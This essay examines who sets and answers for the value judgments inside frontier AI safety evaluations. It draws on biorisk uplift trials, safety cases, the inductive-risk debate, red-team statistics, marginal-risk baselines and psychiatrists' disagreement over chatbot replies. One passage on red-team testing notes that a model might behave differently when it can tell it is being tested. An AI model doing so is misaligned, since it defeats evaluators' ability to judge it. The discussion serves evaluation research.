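# Who should be accountable for the normative standard built into AI safety evaluations

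## Safety evaluations, safety claims and accountability

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before releasing one, a developer tests whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, or by working against the people who run it. A safety evaluation is a test or structured assessment of this kind, used to judge whether the model is safe enough for a particular use.

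A safety test produces a score or a set of expert opinions. To conclude from these that a model is "safe enough", somebody has to decide what counts as harm, how much risk is acceptable, what to compare the model with, and how much proof to require. These value judgments make up the normative standard inside the evaluation. Evidence alone can't settle them, so two biologists who agree on every measurement may still disagree about whether to release the model. It therefore matters who chooses the standard and whether they have to answer for that choice.

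### From a test result to a decision

Companies use safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what to target in the next round of safety training, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide for evaluation designers. The guide uses "safety eval" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for tests of specific capabilities. Release decisions depend on both kinds of test, so the term covers both here.

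A safety claim is a statement, based on evaluations, that a model's risk is acceptable for a stated use. It comes between the evaluation result and the decision. Anthropic says openly that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on evaluations that somebody built. Safety claims also tend to go beyond the results. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose own experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but somebody has to infer one from the other.

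Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the two products on September 1, shows how a developer moves from results to a claim and then to a decision. Based on test scores and expert ratings, the company claimed that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts on whom a novel weapon depends. It also claimed that, with safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk from known weapons was low but "still not negligible". The company then decided to release one trained model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose filters block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is directly accessible only to vetted people and organisations. A developer can also withhold a model from general release,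 as Anthropic did in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### One evaluation, choice by choice

The assessment of Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic explained its reasoning at length in the model's system card. One purpose of the assessment was to determine whether the model had crossed CB-1, a threshold in Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

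Somebody had to choose what level of harm to evaluate for, and the system card uses several. For regulatory purposes, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths in one incident, or a billion dollars of damage. The voluntary policy addresses existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The experts who tested the model for biological risks worked on scenarios much more severe than COVID-19.

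Someone also had to choose the participants and the task. CB-1 is about novices, but the participants in the main trial were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked the protocols on a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants did not have to carry out their protocols, and Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between a perfect protocol and a working virus.

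Anthropic also chose the baseline for comparison. Its general rule was to measure a model's help relative to the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. In the protocol trial itself, the control group was six people with the internet and no AI model. For an earlier trial on planning a weapons acquisition, Anthropic had explained that the right baseline was the most easily accessible alternative, meaning the internet. A model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline, can change depending on which baseline is chosen.

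The pass mark here serves as a warning, since a good score is cause for concern. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The twelve who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, against 6.6 for those who used the company's previous leading model, which is a clear improvement but still far from the mark. The model did pass the mark on other tests. On two long computer-run tasks in virology, the mark was 0.80 and the model scored 0.81 and 0.94. On virology questions with images, the mark was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.574.

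More than a dozen experts also spent time with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic treated a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, the more serious threshold, which concerns novel weapons, a third of the experts, and at least three of them, would have had to give a 4. In a further exercise, a single participant with a credible plan would have been enough. Each of these aggregation rules turns several judgments into one result. The median was exactly 2, and nobody gave a 4. Experts disagreed more when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 a few months later. Two chemistry experts rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

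Some results pointed to CB-1, but the protocol trial did not. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident either way, and applied the safeguards anyway. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes a 2025 passage in which Anthropic reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4, adding protections as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the danger. A developer could instead reverse the burden of proof and wait to add safeguards until somebody has shown that the danger is real.

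*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters, in a trial that did use novices. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone during eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the test had little ability to detect one. A later analysis, which pooled all five tasks, estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results would not satisfy a reader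 who wants proof of harm before acting, nor one who wants harm ruled out, since the range includes a doubling. Both readers face what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, which is more serious when the error would have worse consequences.

The choice of task matters as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions at a computer and did no lab work. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

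Anthropic's subject experts wrote up their findings on Mythos Preview, colleagues commented on them, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then made what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination". Anthropic conceded that its overall conclusion, that catastrophic risks remained low, "involves judgment calls", and that it relies on such judgments more as models reach the maximum score on objectively scored tests.

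### Risk management and the safety case

Older industries have a vocabulary for sorting these choices. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, draw five steps from international standards:

1. Risk planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. Risk identification looks for sources of risk and the events that could follow from them.
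3. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
4. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Risk mitigation reduces the risk until it is.

Most of what AI companies call a safety evaluation belongs to step three, analysis, whereas "risk evaluation" in the standards means step four, judging whether the risk is acceptable. The figure of 4.3 critical failures is a result of analysis. A virologist is well placed to judge whether a protocol would fail, but has no special authority on how much danger the rest of the world should accept. The order of the steps also matters, because the criteria come first, before anyone has seen a result.

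The mark of 1.8 failures helps to show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt and serves as a proxy for a level of risk. It is not quite a risk acceptance criterion, which is a stated rule for deciding whether a given level of risk may be accepted. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a purely illustrative criterion, under which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year.

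They offer it as part of a safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument, with the evidence behind it, for calling a system safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation use such documents routinely. A safety case has four components:

- **objectives**, such as keeping risk below a specific level;
- **arguments** that the system meets them;
- **evidence** for the arguments, where evaluation results go;
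- **scope**, the conditions under which the argument holds.

The developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Readers assume the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues add a requirement that bears directly on the normative standard. The developer must show that the model stayed under the company's own thresholds and also explain why staying under them makes it safe enough.

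Critics of safety cases say that they give false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### The parties

Six kinds of participant come up repeatedly. One is the developer, which builds the model, runs most of the tests and, at present, usually writes the standard.

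Outside evaluators test the model or check the developer's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit, along with SecureBio and Accenture. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The lawyer Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside a company's own staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

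Expert raters supply the individual judgments, as the virologists did for Mythos Preview. They may work for the developer or a contractor. Deloitte graded one early Anthropic trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) recorded no other trial of this kind at any of seven AI companies.

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write the general procedures. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing AI standards address narrow systems and predate frontier models. Regulators can turn a standard into a legal duty. The affected public includes everyone a released pathogen would infect. These people bear the risk but have no part in the process that runs from Anthropic's subject experts to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

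### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The textbook case is a minister before a parliament. An arrangement that lacks one of these elements does not meet Bovens's definition, though it is often useful and still called accountability.

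Accountability differs from causal responsibility and legal liability. An expert whose rating raises the median from 1 to 2 has helped to cause a decision about safeguards, but may not owe anyone an explanation for it. Legal liability arises from a breach of law, usually after someone has suffered harm, and a court can award damages without asking why the mark was set at 1.8 failures. Accountability can start earlier, while the model is still being tested and nobody has done anything wrong.

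Transparency is what people most often mistake for accountability. Publishing a system card gives the public an explanation, but it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to demand a better one. Anthropic says that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, but that it can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them report their conclusions. This provides explanation, questions and judgment, but consequences are less certain. Apollo Research, which conducts such evaluations, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

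The definition gives three tests for a normative standard. The standard is explicit if somebody has written it down. It is attributable if an identifiable decision-holder chose it. A decision-holder is a person or body with the authority to set the standard or accept the risk, and the duty to answer for doing so, and is identifiable if named. The standard is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and get it changed.

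The mark of 1.8 failures passes the first test easily, since anyone can read it. It does less well on the second, because Anthropic names the office that makes the final determination but attributes the mark itself only to a corporate "we". On the third, outsiders can object. After the September release, a group called MCNAIR reviewed the company's finding that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the more serious CB-2 threshold. The group encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments, but Anthropic can choose whether to follow that advice.

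## The value judgments inside an evaluation

The normative standard has four parts: which outcomes count as harm and how bad each one is, how much risk of harm is acceptable, what the evaluator compares the model with, and how much evidence people need before they call the model safe.

An evaluation can also go wrong in ways unrelated to these four choices. In the model card for Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic reported that the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this result to show two problems. The first is measurement error. With only 328 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.33% to 3.09%. The second is technical validity, meaning whether the number measures what people want to know. Anthropic drew five answers to each prompt but reported a rate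 per prompt. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't work out the rate per answer from what Anthropic published.

More prompts would reduce the measurement error, and better reporting would fix the validity problem. Suppose Anthropic had done both, and 1.2% of answers really were harmful. Somebody would still have to decide whether that is too many, and no further test could settle it. In practice, measurement error, validity and this value judgment overlap a little. How much measurement error to accept is partly a question about the burden of proof, and a tester can't choose what to measure without some idea of which harms matter.

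Many test designers leave that idea unstated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring method. For 166 of them, the main or only result was the share of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the grading. A designer who counts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as one failure each is still comparing them, because the score treats them as equal.

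Better statistics don't remove the need for value judgments. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often real users make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. After the adjustment, the model would let through roughly one self-harm request and seven hateful ones in every 100,000 queries, and someone would still have to judge whether the one self-harm request is worse than the seven hateful ones.

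The list of harms can change too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) first drafted *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* about malicious use of advanced capabilities, then widened their definition of intolerable risk to include harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They credit recent policy debates and their own workshops for the change. The same model could therefore be acceptable under the draft and intolerable under the final version.

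### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have argued about the burden of proof for more than seventy years. The classic argument comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
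4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We want much stronger evidence before we accept that the drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before we accept that the buckles are sound. Statistics doesn't remove the choice of how much evidence is enough, because somebody has to pick the significance level, and the usual 5% and 1% are conventions.

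Rudner's argument applies even to a scientist who is doing everything right. He could more easily have pointed out that values influence which problems scientists study, or that scientists have prejudices like everyone else, but he thought these arguments too weak. An opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is simply bad science.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument from inductive risk beyond a study's final conclusion to the work that leads up to it. Her main case is a study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. A contractor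 had assembled the 1990 group of seven at the request of the paper industry. Its members could not agree on how to classify all the slides, so they voted.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide in a dioxin study harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to more cancers among the public. Calling them all malignant may instead burden industry with needless regulation. The tumour count that reaches a regulator therefore already reflects how somebody handled the borderline cases.

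One partial remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received dioxin. Douglas considers this blinding useful, but it couldn't fully work here because the two higher doses left visible signs of liver poisoning, and most of the borderline slides came from those rats.

Interpreting the results raised the same difficulty. The lowest dose produced no detectable rise in cancer, but with about 50 rats per dose, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point. Some scientists concluded that low doses were safe, while others concluded that the study was too small to tell. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

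Douglas limits the role of values. They can affect how much evidence a person needs, but they are not evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Scientists can also leave values aside when a mistake would have no effect outside the laboratory or is extremely unlikely.

AI evaluations often fall outside those limits. A grader who must decide whether a vague step in a virus protocol is a critical failure is in much the same position as the pathologist with a borderline slide. So is a company that must decide what a small trial with no clear effect means.

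### Can scientists just report the probability?

Many critics reject Rudner's first step, that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. They say scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do.

Richard Jeffrey made the best-known version of this reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey thinks that someone deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine only needs to know how likely the vaccine is to be safe, and to weigh that against what is at stake. They can decide to vaccinate without accepting that the vaccine is safe. A hypothesis may also matter to many decisions, with different consequences of error, so no one level of proof would suit them all.

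Rudner anticipated this answer and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and could be wrong about that too. His reply may not work, because being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's own confidence. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that a reasoner who handled probabilities perfectly would not have to make value judgments, but sometimes should. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey's answer.

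Real advisers are not ideal reasoners, and they rarely choose the form of their answer. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) argues that they have to translate their beliefs into whatever format the policy process uses, and that this translation involves value judgments. The experts who rated Claude Mythos Preview had to make such a translation. Anyone who thought the answer lay between 1 and 2 had to choose one of the two, and that choice could move the median across Anthropic's warning mark.

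*In defence of the value free ideal* (Gregor Betz, 2013) offers a more flexible reply than Jeffrey's. Betz concedes that scientists who must give plain yes-or-no answers under uncertainty can't avoid value judgments, but he says they can hedge instead. They can report a range, run several models and publish all the results, or say "if you accept this error rate, then we find the following". Where they know too little even for that, they can say so. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. Betz's motive is democratic, since he does not want a handful of experts to set a society's goals by slipping their values into the findings.

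In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas answers that scientists still have to judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this depends on what would happen if it were wrong. Betz replies that they can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", which nobody worries about in practice. But the more a scientist hedges to reduce the chance of error, the less informative the statement becomes. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and this is one of them.

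Betz seems right that careful scientists can keep many value judgments out of their reports, but this leaves the choice of normative standard to whoever reads the report. Betz imagines a scientist handing a carefully hedged statement to "democratically legitimized decision makers", but at a frontier AI company the scientist hands it to a colleague. The company also can't hedge its decision the way a scientist can hedge a finding, because it eventually has to release the model, restrict it or keep it back.

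The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. Betz recommends stating contested assumptions in an explicit "if" clause, and he notes that Douglas recommends this too. Neither position justifies leaving an evaluation's normative standard unwritten.

### "Safe" as a mixed claim

Jeffrey's reply has another gap. When an evaluator reports a 98% probability that a model is safe, the number may be free of values, but deciding what counts as "safe" still requires a value judgment.

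The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements of this kind mixed claims (*Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, 2018). A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test the claim "Long commutes reduce well-being" with data, but only after they have decided what well-being is. A researcher who equates it with pleasant feelings may get a different answer from the same commuters than one who equates it with achieving one's goals.

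"This model is safe for public release" works the same way. It is an empirical claim that testing can count against, but its truth also depends on whether "safe" covers only mass-casualty weapons or also discrimination, and on how many bad outcomes a model can produce and still count as safe. These value judgments are part of the claim itself, so they would remain even if nobody doubted the facts, whereas inductive risk concerns how sure to be that a claim is true. Betz recognises a related objection, which he calls the semantic critique, and says his argument does not address it.

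An evaluator can reduce the problem by replacing "safe" with something narrower, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to these prompts contained working instructions". This is an improvement because readers can see what was measured, but someone else then has to decide whether the result counts as "safe". Alexandrova thinks scientists can still make mixed claims, but she wants them to make the hidden value judgments explicit, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those whom the claims affect.

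### Two verdicts on the same evidence

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let C1 be the cost of withholding a model that is in fact safe, and C2 the cost of releasing one that is in fact dangerous. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1. Withholding is therefore the cheaper choice when

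*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is 200 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Suppose every expert thinks a model is 2% likely to be dangerous. Someone who accepts the 20-to-1 ratio will release it, and someone who accepts the 200-to-1 ratio will withhold it. They have the same evidence and the same probability, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. More testing would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the probability below 0.5% or above 4.8%.

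The formula allows only two options, whereas a developer can also release a model with filters or only to vetted users. It also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A company that withholds a safe model loses revenue, and its customers lose a useful tool. If it releases a dangerous one, much of the harm may fall on people who never used it. The developer and the public could therefore choose quite different ratios, which is a good reason to ask whose ratio is in use.

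### What a clean test proves

Estimates of the probability *p* often rest mainly on a test in which nothing bad happened. Kaur's paper is about how much evidence such a result provides.

Suppose that testers try 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and the model never gives a harmful answer. If its true rate of harmful answers is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)⁵²⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only rates above that. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing such a test without a failure, and a model that does so once in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

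Kaur concludes that such tests work well for common harms, where a clean result can even be stronger evidence than a single failure, but are less informative for rare ones. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts. If a harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on that many prompts can't halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur says nobody has ruled out that a particular weapons risk is that rare, but doesn't claim that any is.

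These results depend on several assumptions:

- The prompts must be independent. Test designers often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274.
- The scoring rule must stay fixed. A stricter grader will find more harmful answers from the same model.
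- The prompts must resemble those that the model will meet after release. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differed markedly. But these came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.
- The model must behave the same way when it can tell that it is being tested.

All but the second could easily fail in practice, usually making a clean result look better than it is. Skilled human attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. If an expert would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. These percentages are Kaur's illustration, though, and estimating them for a real expert would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

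The limit of what a test can prove is calculable rather than a matter of judgment, as Kaur describes it, only after somebody has supplied the inputs. One of these is the cost ratio from the previous calculation. The table applies Kaur's formula to a reviewer who initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not. "Dangerous" means a particular rate of harmful answers, and "acceptable" means half that rate.

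| Cost ratio (C2/C1) | Cut-off for withholding | Clean prompts needed if "dangerous" means 1 in 100 | Clean prompts needed if it means 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 595 | 5,987 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 915 | 9,204 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1,052 | 10,589 |

The verdict also depends on the reviewer's starting opinion. Under the 1-in-100 definition, a reviewer who put the chance of danger at 50% before testing will lower it to about 7% after a clean run of 520 prompts, and will withhold the model under either the 20-to-1 or the 200-to-1 ratio. A reviewer who started at 20% will lower it to about 1.8%, and the verdict will depend on the ratio.

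### Baselines and marginal risk

How much risk a new AI model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% with only the internet, 1.9% with the AI models already on the market, and 2% once a new model is released. The attack is then twice as likely as it would be with the internet alone, and 0.1 percentage points more likely than it was with the existing models. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the developer should treat the risk that others have already created as a given.

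Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four baselines for measuring marginal risk: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, because absolute risk is so hard to estimate for rare catastrophes, but they are concerned about using competitors as the baseline.

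As of October 2025, at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this comparison, some more explicitly than others. Anthropic's policy at that time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause for its two highest capability tiers. To use it, OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

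This argument makes some sense, since locking down one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get help from another. But Williams and colleagues show that it works only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gains no extra advantage from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The argument hardly applies to accidents, because if a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm additional people.

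They compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold them all liable.

Other industries tend to use comparison to raise standards. A French principle in transport safety, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Standards can fall when an AI developer is allowed to match its least careful competitor instead.

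Small increases in risk also add up. If a company compares each model with its last one and accepts up to 10% more risk each time, the risk after ten releases could be 2.6 times what it was at the start, although no single decision looked reckless. The same can happen across an industry if several companies each make a small exception. Anthropic's general baseline for Mythos Preview, the tools of 2023, avoids this drift because it is fixed. But it becomes less useful over time for judging what a new model adds to the world as it is now. A company could report both comparisons so that readers see the total increase as well as the latest one.

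### The risk tolerance behind a capability threshold

Most frontier developers use capability thresholds and don't state an acceptable level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from an industry body, explains why. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for frontier AI, and capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The Forum also says that setting explicit risk limits would involve difficult discussions about "normative tradeoffs".

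Using a capability threshold postpones those discussions but doesn't avoid the trade-offs. Estimating risk from a capability requires knowing at least how many people will try to misuse the model and how much it improves their chances. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the point where a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. If 100 people try each year, the developer is tolerating an added risk of about 1% a year. If 1,000 people try, the added risk is nearly 10%. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the risk will grow as more people gain access to the model.

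The calculation can also start from a risk limit. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for an event that kills at least 1,000 people was one in ten million per year. If there were 100 attempts a year, a model could add no more than about one in a billion to each attacker's chance of success without exceeding that limit. A trial with a few dozen participants could not come close to detecting such a small increase.

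Raman and colleagues write that capability thresholds "can encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways". They don't think numerical risk limits are an easy alternative, because estimates for rare or unprecedented events rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a range too wide to base a limit on. Their advice includes leaving a margin of safety, mapping the likelihood of bad outcomes against their severity, and involving a wide group of people in setting the threshold.

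A developer could follow much of this advice without claiming more precision than it has. It could publish how many attempts it assumed, how large an increase in the odds of success it was prepared to accept, and its reasons for both. Critics could then dispute each assumption separately. For example, how much help counts as significant under Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on how many people are likely to try and how many successes anyone is willing to risk, and the second can't be determined through virology.

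## Expert disagreement and what averaging does to it

Evaluators often ask several experts to rate a model's output and then combine the ratings into one result. Averaging works well when the ratings differ because of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. But when the experts disagree about what is acceptable, the average is a new standard that may not be held by any of them. Evaluators need to know why the ratings differ before deciding how to combine them.

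### Why experts disagree

Suppose two psychiatrists read a chatbot's reply to someone who has mentioned suicidal thoughts. One rates the reply as safe and the other doesn't. The four likely reasons are error, different information, ambiguous instructions and different standards.

One of the psychiatrists may have made an error, perhaps by misreading the reply. The best check is to show both the same reply again a few weeks later. If either changes their answer for no particular reason, at least part of the disagreement is due to chance.

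Two experts may disagree because they have different information. One might picture a fourteen-year-old alone at home while the other pictures an adult with a therapist, or one might know of research the other has never read. An evaluator can test this by supplying the missing facts and seeing whether the ratings converge.

Experts may disagree because the instructions are ambiguous. One psychiatrist may take "safe" to mean that the reply won't make things worse, while another takes it to mean that the reply gives a crisis line number. Much more disagreement on one question than on the rest of the form suggests this problem. An evaluator can ask raters to explain the question in their own words, or reword it and collect new ratings.

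Finally, the two psychiatrists may have different standards. They agree about what the reply contains and what is likely to happen next, but not about whether the reply is good enough. Their judgments should then differ in the same direction from one reply to the next, both should be able to give reasons for the difference, and it should remain when they have better information and clearer instructions. A consistent difference doesn't by itself show that their standards differ, because someone who has misunderstood a question may misunderstand it every time.

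An expert split is a disagreement that remains after qualified experts have discussed the same evidence. That discussion should have exposed most errors and gaps in information. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, recommends treating disagreement among raters as a sign of a possible fault in the test item or procedure, rather than as noise to average away.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

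Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tried to find out why experts disagree about such replies. They wrote 90 messages that a troubled user might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. The topics included suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message, giving 360 replies.

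Three certified psychiatrists, A, B and C, rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Afterward, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of it, which rest on different assumptions. The form that Jafari and colleagues used for a single rater is

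ICC = *V*(replies) / (*V*(replies) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest)).

*V*(replies) is the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. *V*(raters) comes from some raters being stricter than others, and *V*(rest) from everything else, including mistakes and individual reactions to particular replies. An ICC of 1 means the ratings vary only because the replies differ. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

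The second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement among raters on the same reply with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than shuffling gives 0. A negative value means raters disagree more than they would after shuffling. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw conclusions.

| Factor | ICC (one rater) | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
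|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
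| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) are poor. The average of three ratings is more reliable than one rating, but even for averages, the ICC ranged from only 0.223 for boundaries to 0.556 for active listening.

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply explains the model's limits and tells the user when to seek professional help. C rated 332 of the 360 replies (92%) as 2, while A mostly gave ratings of 3, 4 or 5. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2.

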